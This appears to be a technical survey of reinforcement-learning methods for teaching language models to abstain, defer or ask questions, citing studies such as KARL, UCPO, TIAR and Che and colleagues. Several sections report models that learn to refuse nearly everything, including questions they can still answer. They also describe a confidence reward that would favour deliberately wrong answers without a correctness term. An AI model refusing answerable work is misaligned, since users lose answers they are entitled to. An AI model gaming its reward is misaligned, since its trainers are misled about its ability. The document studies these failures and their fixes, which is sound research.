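| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Both reinforcement-learning runs started from the same model, so rare sampling can't explain why abstentions fell to almost nothing in the run with the binary reward. The training log shows that the drop came early. Under the ternary reward, the share of abstentions rose during training in groups that contained only abstentions and wrong answers, where abstaining received the highest reward.

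The extra abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers. Compared with the binary run, the ternary run gave 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 4 points fewer right ones. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the ternary model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary model nearly always gave a wrong answer. The ternary reward lost more right answers on unfamiliar material. On average across CRAG and three benchmarks that were not part of training, it cut wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8% and right answers from 52.2% to 44.4%.

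Wei and colleagues rank the models by a truthfulness score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This score is the ternary reward averaged over the test, so the ranking favours the model trained on that reward. A user who valued right answers and didn't mind errors would prefer the binary model.

As expected, the model abstained more often as the reward for abstaining, r, increased. It abstained on 15% of the CRAG questions at r = −0.5, 24% at r = 0 and 34% at r = 0.5. When a simple rule-based check replaced the language-model grader, the trained model abstained almost every time.

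In another experiment, the researchers sampled 256 responses to each training question, marked the question as unknown if none was right, and gave +1 for abstaining on it. This raised the average truthfulness score under the binary reward from 4.5 to 11.7, but lowered it slightly under the ternary reward, from 25.6 to 23.2. One likely reason for the drop is that the labels describe the model before training, while its knowledge and skill change during training. The ternary reward doesn't need these labels, because each new group of rollouts shows how well the current model answers.

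In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast from an early phase of their work. They trained two versions of each of three models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters), one with a binary reward and one with a reward that penalised errors, then scored both with a rule that penalised errors. On TriviaQA, the binary-reward versions scored 0.13 to 0.34 points lower, on a scale where abstaining gets zero and a right answer gets at most 0.4.

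### Mixing in questions that have no answer

Another way to get abstention rewarded is to change the training questions. If every problem has an answer and abstaining gets no reward, an abstention can never score higher than a correct attempt. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect of such training on four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems, and every prompt gave the model the option of writing "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

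After ordinary training, the models refused less often on all three test sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30% of unanswerable word problems to 8%. Other models' refusal rates ended at or near zero.

To reverse this, the researchers asked OpenAI's o3-mini to make some of the problems unanswerable by removing a key number, making a condition vague or adding a contradiction. In a sample they checked by hand, 87% of the edited problems were valid, so training also rewarded some refusals it should not have. The reward was 1 for solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one and 0 otherwise, so a refusal still counted as a failure on most problems.

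Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones was enough for three of the four models:

| Model | Refuses edited problems, ordinary training | Refuses edited problems, 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on MATH-500, before and after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 70%, 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 72%, 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 43%, 40% |
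| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 70%, 70% |

Accuracy fell further on some other tests, by up to ten percentage points on a set of 40 competition problems. The refusals also carried over to factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of these. But all five answerable test sets were mathematics, so this figure doesn't show whether the model recognised that it couldn't answer the questions or refused them because they were of an unfamiliar kind.

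Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed a higher share of unanswerable training problems to learn to refuse. Its average refusal rate over the three unanswerable test sets stayed near 0.15 when 0%, 1% or 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, then rose to about 0.9 at 30% and 0.95 at 50%. Accuracy on answerable problems stayed about the same at 30% but fell from about 0.49 to 0.43 at 50%.

The earlier example of a single deferral logit shared by all prompts suggests why the proportion of unanswerable problems matters. If the model solves half of the answerable problems, the average push on that logit would be −0.35 with 10% unanswerable problems, the same as in the earlier example. It would be −0.05 with 30% and +0.25 with 50%.

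When 10% of the training problems are unanswerable, a model that couldn't tell them from the answerable ones would learn never to refuse. The three larger models evidently could tell them apart, since they refused most unanswerable problems while still solving the others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's results at 30% suggest that it could too. At 10%, the shared push may have suppressed its refusals before it learned to tie them to the right problems, and the run may have ended too soon for it to recover. Sampling could explain the difference equally well, because tripling the share of unanswerable problems also triples the number of chances for a refusal to earn a reward. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

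Removing the unanswerable problems from the training recipe in *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) cut the refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 68.1% to 4.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 57.2% to 67.5%, partly because the model wrongly refused only 0.5% of them, down from 20.4% with the full recipe.

### What a supervised warm start adds

Several experiments compare reinforcement learning with and without a warm start, using models with very different starting deferral rates. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two of the models in the table on problems that lack a necessary premise (*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*).

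| Study and behaviour | Before training | Reinforcement learning alone | Warm start, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues: abstains on mathematics | 0.03% | 0% | 39% |
| Liang and colleagues: refuses and explains what is missing | 0.6% | 8.5% | 55.1% |
| Jha and colleagues: abstains on medical questions (r = −0.25) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Liang and colleagues: refuses, with or without a correct explanation | 9.4% | 65.1% | 68.1% |
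| Gu and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstains | 18.6% | 52.7% | 61.1% |
| Gu and colleagues: Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking abstains | 21.1% | 63.6% | 69.2% |

When a model already deferred in at least 6% of cases, reinforcement learning alone could make deferral common if the reward favoured it. With r = 0 instead of −0.25, Granite's deferral rate on the medical questions reached 78% without a warm start. The two behaviours that started below 1% stayed rare without a warm start. This pattern fits the theory, but the rows differ in task, model and reward.

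Liang and colleagues' results are the most informative because the same runs show both refusals and explanations of what is missing. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems. On those problems, "I don't know" earned a reward of 0.3, and correctly stating what was missing earned another 0.7. Reinforcement learning alone raised refusals almost as much as the full recipe, which added a warm start on 4,600 written examples. But only 13% of the refusals came with a correct explanation, compared with 81% under the full recipe.

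The small model could often find the missing information but rarely stated it unprompted. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the untrained model refused and explained correctly on 44.4% of the unanswerable questions. This makes it unlikely that the model rarely stated what was missing because it couldn't work it out.

The reward also did little to encourage explanations. Liang and colleagues compared the grader they used in training with a stronger model on 174 explanations. The stronger model accepted 153, but the training grader accepted only 59 of those. When all five rollouts in a group refuse without a correct explanation, their rewards have zero variance, so the group provides no training signal toward explaining. Both effects lower the chance that a good explanation earns more than a bare refusal, which adds to the problem of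 rare sampling.

Gu and colleagues examined the reasoning to find where it failed to lead to deferral. Before training, the DeepSeek model identified the missing premise in 45% of its responses but abstained in only 19%. In the others, it typically assumed a value and continued. Reinforcement learning without a warm start raised these shares to 65% and 53%. Abstention was therefore much more common after the model had identified the problem than overall, which gave training more abstentions to reinforce.

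The paper's own method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model begin its reasoning with a verdict on whether the question is answerable. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop and abstain. A warm start on 1,091 examples teaches this format, and the reward then depends on whether the verdict matches the final response. After this training, the DeepSeek model abstained on 88.5% of the incomplete questions and the Qwen model on 72.4%. The DeepSeek figure is far above the 61.1% in the table, which comes from a warm start without the verdict. The format and its reward therefore seem to matter more than the warm start, although each configuration was trained only once.

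Warm starts can also teach too much deferral. After the Judge-Then-Solve warm start alone, the Qwen model answered only 77% of the questions that had all the necessary information. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 95%. Policy-gradient training can reduce a common mistake more easily than it can teach a rare action, because the model keeps sampling the mistake. But in Liang and colleagues' runs, wrongful refusals rose from 17.3% after the warm start to 20.4% after reinforcement learning, even though each one carried a one-point penalty.

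More supervised training can replace reinforcement learning if the developer cares mainly about deferral. Liang and colleagues extended the warm start with written solutions to the problems they had set aside for reinforcement learning. The resulting model refused 78.4% of the unanswerable questions and explained 63.6% correctly, both higher than with the full recipe. But its accuracy on answerable questions was 47.1%, compared with 57.2% for the full recipe, and the method required a much larger model to write the solutions.

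### Prompting and answer selection

A prompt can make deferral common without any training. Gu and colleagues told their untrained models to check first whether a question included all the necessary information. The DeepSeek model then abstained on 52.7% of the incomplete questions and the Qwen model on 65.8%, almost exactly what reinforcement learning alone had achieved. Liang and colleagues' five prompt examples raised their 3-billion-parameter model's refusal rate from 9.4% to 59.2%, but also caused a few more wrongful refusals.

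Prompts could also help during training by making the model sample deferrals more often. An instruction alone may not be enough, since Granite almost never abstained on mathematics despite being told to answer only if certain. Terven and colleagues also included a worked example of abstaining in every prompt. Their model, Qwen3-14B, abstained on about 21% of TriviaQA questions before training and on 54% to 72%, depending on the variant, after reinforcement learning without a warm start.

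The main experiment tests whether training the model to abstain works better than letting it always answer and using a separate scorer to decide whether to show the answer. Each question comes with a threshold τ. The reward is 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds τ. The simplest scorer prompts the original model to judge whether its own answer is true, then uses 500 questions with known answers to convert the model's confidence into a probability. A more elaborate scorer, the learned selector, is an add-on to the model trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong.

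| Method on TriviaQA | Questions answered | Wrong among those | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, four variants | 27.5% to 46.3% | 22.1% to 31.0% | −0.027 to +0.009 |
| Confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 |

All four reinforcement learning variants improved greatly on the prompt alone, but their average scores were lower than the filter's. The learned selector beat the filter by 0.018, with a 99% interval from 0.010 to 0.026. Its comparison with reinforcement learning is less exact, because those runs used 504 questions each and the selector used 2,000. Results also varied widely between repeated runs. For instance, making the reward follow the threshold in the prompt helped in two runs and hurt in a third.

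Part of the difficulty lies in what a group without abstentions can teach. Terven and colleagues use the leave-one-out advantage. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that every answer earns c − τ. If all the rollouts are answers, the advantage of rollout i is

(cᵢ − τ) − average of the other (c − τ) = cᵢ − average of the other c

The threshold affects the update only when a group mixes answers with abstentions. In a group with no abstentions, the threshold cancels, and training pushes the model towards right answers in the same way whether the penalty for a mistake is small or large. Terven and colleagues note this property but do not claim that it caused the variation between runs.

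The selector avoids the sampling problem because it learns from whether each of the model's answers is right or wrong, so its training doesn't require the model to sample abstentions. It does depend on the questions resembling those it trained on. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, it beat the filter on average but scored −0.012, so always abstaining would have been better. The best reinforcement-learning variant scored −0.023 on the same set.

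Grading errors affect all these results. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer. When they reviewed 150 responses by hand, they found 40 correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong. They had chosen the sample to cover particular kinds of case, so it doesn't give an overall error rate. In training, every such mistake makes answering look worse than it is and pushes the model towards abstaining. The selector's advantage over the filter on TriviaQA remained after they corrected the reviewed cases.

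For the backup agent, a selector could inspect a delete command before it runs and block the command if it looked likely to be wrong. Another component would then have to write the question to the user.

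## Controlled experiments: when abstention takes over

A model trained to abstain stops writing answers, unlike a selector, which withholds answers the model has already written. If the model comes to abstain on almost every question, it rarely samples an answer, so training provides little evidence of where answering would score well.

### The abstention trap

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions from real web searches. Under a binary reward, abstentions vanished early and accuracy then rose steadily. Under the ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1, abstentions surged and accuracy fell. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All eight rollouts in each group then earned 0, so learning stopped.

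To trace the cause, the researchers sampled eight responses per question from untrained models and sorted the groups by the kinds of response they contained. Most of the groups that could affect how a model learns to abstain contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, an abstention scores above the average whenever it earns more than a wrong answer. Because GRPO normalises rewards, even a tiny difference produces a full-sized advantage.

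Training the model to abstain makes sense on questions it will never get right, but the ternary reward starts to favor abstaining before training has improved the model's answers. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, abstaining earns a higher average reward than answering, even though more training might have raised its accuracy to 60%. Once the model abstains on that question, it no longer samples the answers it would need to improve. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

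Their remedy makes each rollout's reward depend on the others in its group. If at least one of the eight rollouts is correct, correct answers earn +1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. In the first half of training, only half of the questions use this reward. The rest use a binary reward, under which a group with no correct answers produces no gradient. In the second half of training, every question uses the group-dependent reward.

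| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ternary reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
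| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Both models gave more right answers with KARL than with the ternary reward, but also more wrong ones. When scored with the ternary reward, KARL raised Llama's result from 23.4 to 26.0 points per 100 questions, so training on the ternary reward had left Llama too cautious to maximize that reward. Qwen's result fell from 6.8 to 2.1 points.

Part of the difference comes from a lower break-even point. Suppose each answer has probability q of being right and the other seven rollouts all answer. An answer receives an average reward of 2q − 1. An abstention receives +1 if all seven answers are wrong and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2(1 − q)⁷ − 1. Abstaining has a higher expected reward when (1 − q)⁷ > q, which holds when q is below about 20%, compared with 50% under the ternary reward. Besides delaying the push to abstain, KARL therefore encourages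 answers with q between about 20% and 50%, which the ternary reward would discourage.

### A run that lost its abstentions

One variant of KARL, which is directly relevant to rare sampling, used the binary reward on every question in the first half of training. The model stopped abstaining and did not start again in the second half. The final model got 55.5% of the questions right and 44.5% wrong. When the binary reward covered 75% of the questions instead, the final model abstained on 47%.

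Both runs started from the same model and used the same reward in the second half, which covered 9,600 questions, or 76,800 rollouts. Whenever all eight answers to a question were wrong, an abstention would have earned +1 instead of −1. Since 44.5% of its final answers were wrong, the model must have met many such questions. Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to the absence of abstentions from the rollouts. This comparison supports that explanation better than Jha and colleagues' mathematics run could, because abstaining clearly had the higher reward on part of the data. Gao and colleagues don't report how accurate each model was at the switch, but the models seem unlikely to have differed enough in ability to explain the gap between 0% and 47%.

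The training questions also have to include some that the model can't answer. When KARL was trained on questions that the original model got about 90% right, the resulting model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. Nearly every training group contained a right answer, so the reward almost always penalised abstaining.

### Opposite failures from the same reward

A fixed reward for abstaining can lead a model to abstain always or almost never. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value in between for expressing uncertainty. When that value was 0.5 or above, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended up expressing uncertainty on 100% of the training problems. Qwen3-8B's rate stayed near 0%.

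Before training, Llama averaged 19% on five mathematics tests and Qwen averaged 75%. With a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, the break-even accuracy is 50%, so Llama should have abstained often and Qwen rarely. But Llama could solve 46% of the problems in one of the tests, MATH-500, so it probably should not have abstained on every problem.

Zeng and colleagues compute the advantages of answers without counting the abstentions, then give each abstention a multiple of the right answers' advantage. The multiple is

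P(wrong) / (P(abstain) + P(wrong)) × (1 − P(abstain)) − P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong)) × P(abstain)

where each P is a share of the group. In a group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the multiple is 0.42. With one right answer, one wrong one and six abstentions, it is −0.34, so training pushes back against abstaining once abstentions dominate. However, the method discards any group that lacks either a right or a wrong answer. It learns nothing from an impossible question, where every answer is wrong, and can't rescue a model that has stopped answering.

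### Silencing questions that the model can answer

A model may abstain often because training went wrong or because it doesn't know the answers. Che and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by testing whether the model could still answer the questions it had stopped answering.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, with a penalty of 4.5 points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only when the model has more than an 82% chance of being right. Of the training questions, 80% were hard, with a 15% to 35% chance of a right answer, and 20% were easy, with at least a 90% chance. At typical accuracies of 25% and 95%, answering scores about −3.1 points on a hard question and +0.7 on an easy one, or −2.4 on average across the mix. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones.

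The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, and a refusal ended the output, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples. They also used leave-one-out advantages, which don't require dividing by the standard deviation, so that division couldn't have caused the result.

In all three runs, each with a different random seed, the median probability of answering 500 easy questions held out from training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of these questions right. They sampled 256 forced answers to each question at several checkpoints. For at least 432 of the 500 questions in every run, they could say with 95% confidence that the model's accuracy stayed above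 the 82% break-even point throughout.

As a control, the researchers repeated each run with the same random numbers, but set the reward advantages on the hard questions to zero and kept the KL penalty. The median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs. In the original runs, the reward updates on hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering easy ones through the weights they share, as in the earlier example of a single deferral logit for all prompts.

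The KL penalty should have pulled the model back towards its original habit of answering. The theory explains why it didn't. Let p be the probability of answering, v its logit, v₀ the starting logit, m the average reward for answering and β the strength of the penalty. For a single answer-or-abstain decision, the logit changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × (m − β(v − v₀))

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the reward and the penalty, so both shrink as answers become rare. Suppose the probability of answering has fallen from 88% to 0.1% with β = 0.01. Inside the brackets, the penalty then contributes only +0.09, compared with −2.4 from the average reward in this mix, and p(1 − p) reduces both about a thousandfold. A penalty on the reverse divergence, which becomes infinite as p approaches zero, would stop the fall at an answer rate roughly proportional to β.

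Measurements on a fixed batch at the end of training matched this account. The reward gradient's norm was 0, and the norm of the gradient of the KL penalty on the answer-or-refuse choice was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient's norm was 108 at the same step.

A developer watching only the average reward could miss the collapse, because replacing losing answers with abstentions raises the average towards zero. The reward rose over the first stretch of training in two of the three runs. The third run collapsed before that stretch ended.

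### A collapse that lasted 6,000 steps

Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed, although it was less likely to answer at the start. Given the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Training pushed the median probability of answering easy questions to about 0.0001, where it stayed for roughly 6,000 steps. The paired control rose from 0.56 to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

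The collapsed model recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65 because the model still refused some questions. Che and colleagues explain such recoveries by a slow shift in the model's few remaining answers towards easy questions, until answering earns a positive average reward and becomes more common. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not recover within 8,000 steps.

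The recovery shows that total abstention isn't necessarily permanent, but this evidence comes from a single run. A developer who stopped after 5,000 steps would have released a model that refused almost everything, and nothing in the reward would have indicated that it would later recover.

### Training confidence and abstaining afterwards

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the developer shows the answer only if c exceeds the break-even point. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

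2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The last term is the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. It is a proper scoring rule, so the best confidence to report is the true chance of being right. If that chance is q, the expected reward changes with the reported confidence c at the rate 2(q − c), which pushes c up when it is too low and down when it is too high. This rate doesn't include the probability of answering, so the push doesn't weaken when answers look unpromising.

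The reward includes the 2Y term because the confidence score alone can reward ignorance. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 gets an average confidence score of 0.79. If it deliberately gave wrong answers and reported 0, it would get 1.00. With the 2Y term, the honest attempt averages 1.39 and the deliberate failure still gets 1.00. With any weight on correctness above 1, greater accuracy raises the average reward at every level of ability.

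| Model | Answers shown | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, start | 47% | 43% | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, step 8,000 (three runs) | 78% to 81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, step 8,000 (one run) | 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

Training on the same data that had made the model stop answering under the penalty rule now improved coverage (the share of answers shown), accuracy and calibration. The smaller model's confidence estimates were still poor, since reporting 0.5 every time would give a Brier score of 0.25. In a shorter variant with a different optimizer, coverage rose to about 60% and accuracy to 57%, but the Brier score stayed near 0.27. The larger model's result is much stronger, though it needs repeating.

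The confidence came from a small linear layer that reads the model's internal state after the prompt. The researchers did not ask the model to write its confidence in words, and such reports might behave differently. In simulation, the repair also depended on scoring every level of confidence. When the researchers made the score flat below a threshold of 0.750, learned confidence got stuck at 0.7499 because the flat score provided no gradient to lower it further.

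### An abstention reward that adapts to difficulty

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps abstention as an action and adjusts its advantage according to the question's difficulty. It computes GRPO's advantages with the ternary reward, then adds 1 − 2s to each abstention's advantage, where s is the fraction of the group's attempted answers that are correct. The added term is +1 if every attempted answer is wrong, 0 if half are correct and −1 if all are correct.

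Changing the abstention reward before normalisation would also change the advantage of right answers. Suppose a group has one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, so that s = 0.2. Under the ternary reward, the right answer has an advantage of +1.98. Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.6 would raise the group's average and reduce that advantage to +1.34. Adding 0.6 to each abstention's advantage after normalisation raises it from +0.54 to +1.14 and leaves the right answer's advantage at +1.98.

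The method doesn't address the abstention trap. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, it adds a full point to every abstention, which strengthens the push toward abstaining that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. If every rollout abstains, the method adds nothing.

The tests were too short to show whether this matters. Pan and colleagues trained each model once, for 20 steps, on 656 questions from the same source as Wei and colleagues' training data. On AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable, outdated and underspecified questions, their Llama model beat the plain ternary version on 17 of 31 datasets. If each comparison were a coin flip, 17 or more wins would occur about 36% of the time. Accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 72.6% against 72.7%.

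### A threshold outside the model

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove the abstention reward. They train a model for accuracy alone, then use a separate confidence estimate to decide which answers to show. Their best estimator is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer is right. Unlike Che and colleagues, they fit the probe after reinforcement learning has finished.

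They also compared methods more fairly than most papers in this area. A model that answers fewer questions usually makes fewer mistakes, whether or not it is good at choosing which to answer. So for each model trained to abstain, they adjusted the threshold on their own model until it answered the same share of questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that were wrong, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions.

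| Method trained to abstain | That method | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| Ternary reward, r = 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| Zeng and colleagues' method | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The advantage over the ternary reward is small and uneven. Across three values of r, the accuracy-trained model made fewer errors in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. Nearly all of the advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model. On the other two models, the ternary reward was slightly better.

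Measuring abstention and answer accuracy separately explains why the methods perform so similarly. The original models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which the ternary-trained models abstained. A threshold based on how much repeated answers disagreed in meaning did about as well, at 84.6%, without training the model. The ternary reward outperformed that threshold because it improved the models' answers, which training for accuracy can also do.

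Moving the threshold lets one model answer anywhere from none to all of the questions. Changing the abstention reward, r, gave much less control. Across r = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. For Qwen2.5-7B, raising r from −1 to −0.9 caused an abrupt drop in this share, and further increases had little consistent effect. GRPO's normalisation would produce this pattern in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. However, Wei and colleagues saw abstention rise steadily with r on their data, so the effect varies with the task.

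### Why Wei and colleagues' model kept answering

After training with the ternary reward, Wei and colleagues' model still answered 76% of the questions. Che and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The penalty for a wrong answer was 1, the value at which GRPO's normalisation doesn't shift the break-even point. The training questions also came with retrieved documents, so answering all of them may not have lost points on average.

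The second condition is consistent with the other runs that used an equivalent reward. Subtracting wrong answers from right answers before training roughly indicates whether answering earned a positive reward on average.

| Model and task | Right minus wrong before training | Abstention after or late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | +51 points | Near 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions with documents | +5 | 24% |
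| Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | −17 | 54%, or 100% with small batches |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions | −22 | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | −62 | 100% |

A sensible policy would also abstain more on questions the model is less able to answer, so this ordering can't distinguish a collapse from appropriate abstention. Only Che and colleagues showed that a model had stopped answering questions it could still answer.

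A model can also keep answering some questions when answering all of them would lose points on average. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts, the original Qwen2.5-7B got 53% wrong even among the 37% of questions where Zhang and colleagues' probe was most confident, so answering everything would have lost points. Yet their ternary-trained version still answered about 20% of the questions and got 71% of those right. The theory allows this because a model that can separate easy from hard questions well enough needn't end up abstaining on everything.

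Che and colleagues' live experiments cover one model family and short factual questions, which they mixed so that answering everything would be a losing strategy. The models refused with a single token. The runs on NaturalQuestions and mathematics suggest that refusals in ordinary words can also take over, but those runs lacked the control used to identify the cause.

### Asking and pausing

The repair works for factual questions because the grader can score an answer that no user sees. In training, the backup agent could similarly propose a deletion in a copy of the file system and report its confidence that it had picked the right folder. In real use, it would pause for confirmation whenever that confidence fell below a threshold. The developer could set the threshold high for permanent deletion and low for listing files, without retraining the agent.

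Asking a question is harder to handle this way, because its value depends on what the user replies and what the agent does next. Suppose the agent picks the right folder with probability q if it acts now and with probability s after asking, and the question costs the user k points of time. With +1 for a right deletion and −λ for a wrong one, asking beats acting when

(1 + λ)(s − q) > k

A confidence report estimates q but not s. With λ = 4.5 and k = 0.5, asking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than nine percentage points. At q = 0.85, the agent would pass the 82% threshold and delete, even if asking would raise its chance of success to 99% and give a higher expected reward. At q = 0.6, the agent would not delete, but if the user doesn't know which folder is right either, asking wastes time and the agent should stop.

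An agent could learn to estimate s from conversations with a simulated user, but only if they include questions and replies. An agent that is always forced to act during training never practises wording a question or using the reply. Pan and colleagues didn't test this, and they note that their method doesn't capture clarifying questions in longer conversations. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it either, and they leave agent tasks to future work.

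## Agents that can ask or stop: training experiments and observed behaviour

Asking which folder to delete helps only if the agent acts on the reply. Training therefore has to teach the agent both to ask and to act on the answer, and each skill is hard to learn while the other is weak.

### Delayed credit for a question

Suppose the backup agent picks the right folder half the time when it guesses. If it asks, the user names the right folder. The agent follows the reply with probability u and otherwise guesses as before. The reward is +1 for deleting the right folder and −1 for deleting a wrong one, so on average guessing earns 0 and asking earns u.

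An agent that always follows the reply gains a full point by asking. By the earlier formula, it needs 108 units of training time to go from asking 1% of the time to asking 50%. An agent that follows only 10% of replies gains a tenth of a point. It can learn to follow more of them, but only from rollouts in which it asked. With p as the probability of asking, the expected updates per unit of learning rate are

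logit for asking: p(1 − p) × u

logit for following the reply: p × u(1 − u)

Each update is small if either p or u is small. With p at 1% and u at 10%, both updates are about 0.001. Solving the two equations numerically gives about 610 units before the agent asks half the time.

Even a small penalty for asking makes early learning much harder. If each question subtracts 0.2 points for the user's time, asking earns u − 0.2, which is −0.1 at first. The asking rate then falls from 1% to 0.67% over nearly 900 units, until the agent follows a fifth of the replies and asking begins to earn a positive reward.

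GRPO also spreads one advantage over the whole episode, so a question shares the fate of everything that comes after it. Take a group of eight in which two rollouts contain the same question and get the same correct reply:

| Rollouts | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks, follows the reply, deletes the right folder | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | Asks, ignores the reply, deletes the wrong folder | −1 | −1 |
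| 3 | Guesses right | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | Guesses wrong | −1 | −1 |

The update raises the probability of the question in one rollout and lowers it by the same amount in the other, although the user's answer was equally useful in both. It also reinforces three lucky guesses. With u at 10%, 45% of the agent's questions end in a wrong deletion. Longer tasks add more chances to fail for reasons unrelated to the question. If 20 more steps follow the reply and each succeeds 97% of the time, 46% of episodes fail even when the agent understood the reply.

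### Information self-locking

Zou, Chen and colleagues found this mutual dependence in trained models (*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, 2026). They used three kinds of task, each rewarded only at the end. In preference estimation, the agent must work out how much a simulated user cares about each attribute of a set of items. Each round, it picks two items and some attributes, and the user says which item is better on those attributes. In MediQ, the agent interviews a simulated patient and chooses among possible answers to a medical question. In FloDial, it troubleshoots a fault that a user reports.

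The researchers measured how good the agent's questions were separately from how well it used the replies. In preference estimation, a question counted as informative if each item beat the other on at least one of the chosen attributes, since otherwise the reply would be obvious in advance. In MediQ, they counted the new clinical facts in each reply. To measure how well the agent used replies, they checked whether its stated estimate moved towards the truth.

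When researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO, the reward could rise without the questions becoming more informative, and sometimes the questions got worse. The agent's use of replies improved only slightly. When the researchers passed the same questions and replies to a stronger method of updating the estimate, either a hand-written rule or a frontier model, informative questions correlated much more strongly with reward. The agent's poor use of replies had therefore kept its better questions from reliably earning more reward during training.

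A further test on MediQ replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.5 before training and from 61 to 55.5 after training, so the replies added about half as many points after training as before. Training raised the score without usable replies by 25 points, which suggests that the agent mainly got better at answering from the opening description.

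Zou and colleagues also derive limits on how fast an agent can improve when both skills are weak. Let I be the informativeness of its questions, C its skill at using replies and η the learning rate. Leaving out smaller terms,

change in I ≤ η × α × C

change in C ≤ η × (β₁ × I + β₂ × C)

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants. Question quality can improve only in proportion to the agent's current use of replies, and the use of replies depends partly on the quality of the questions. It follows that the agent needs some minimum number of updates to leave the low-skill region. That minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/I, however, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training can never escape.

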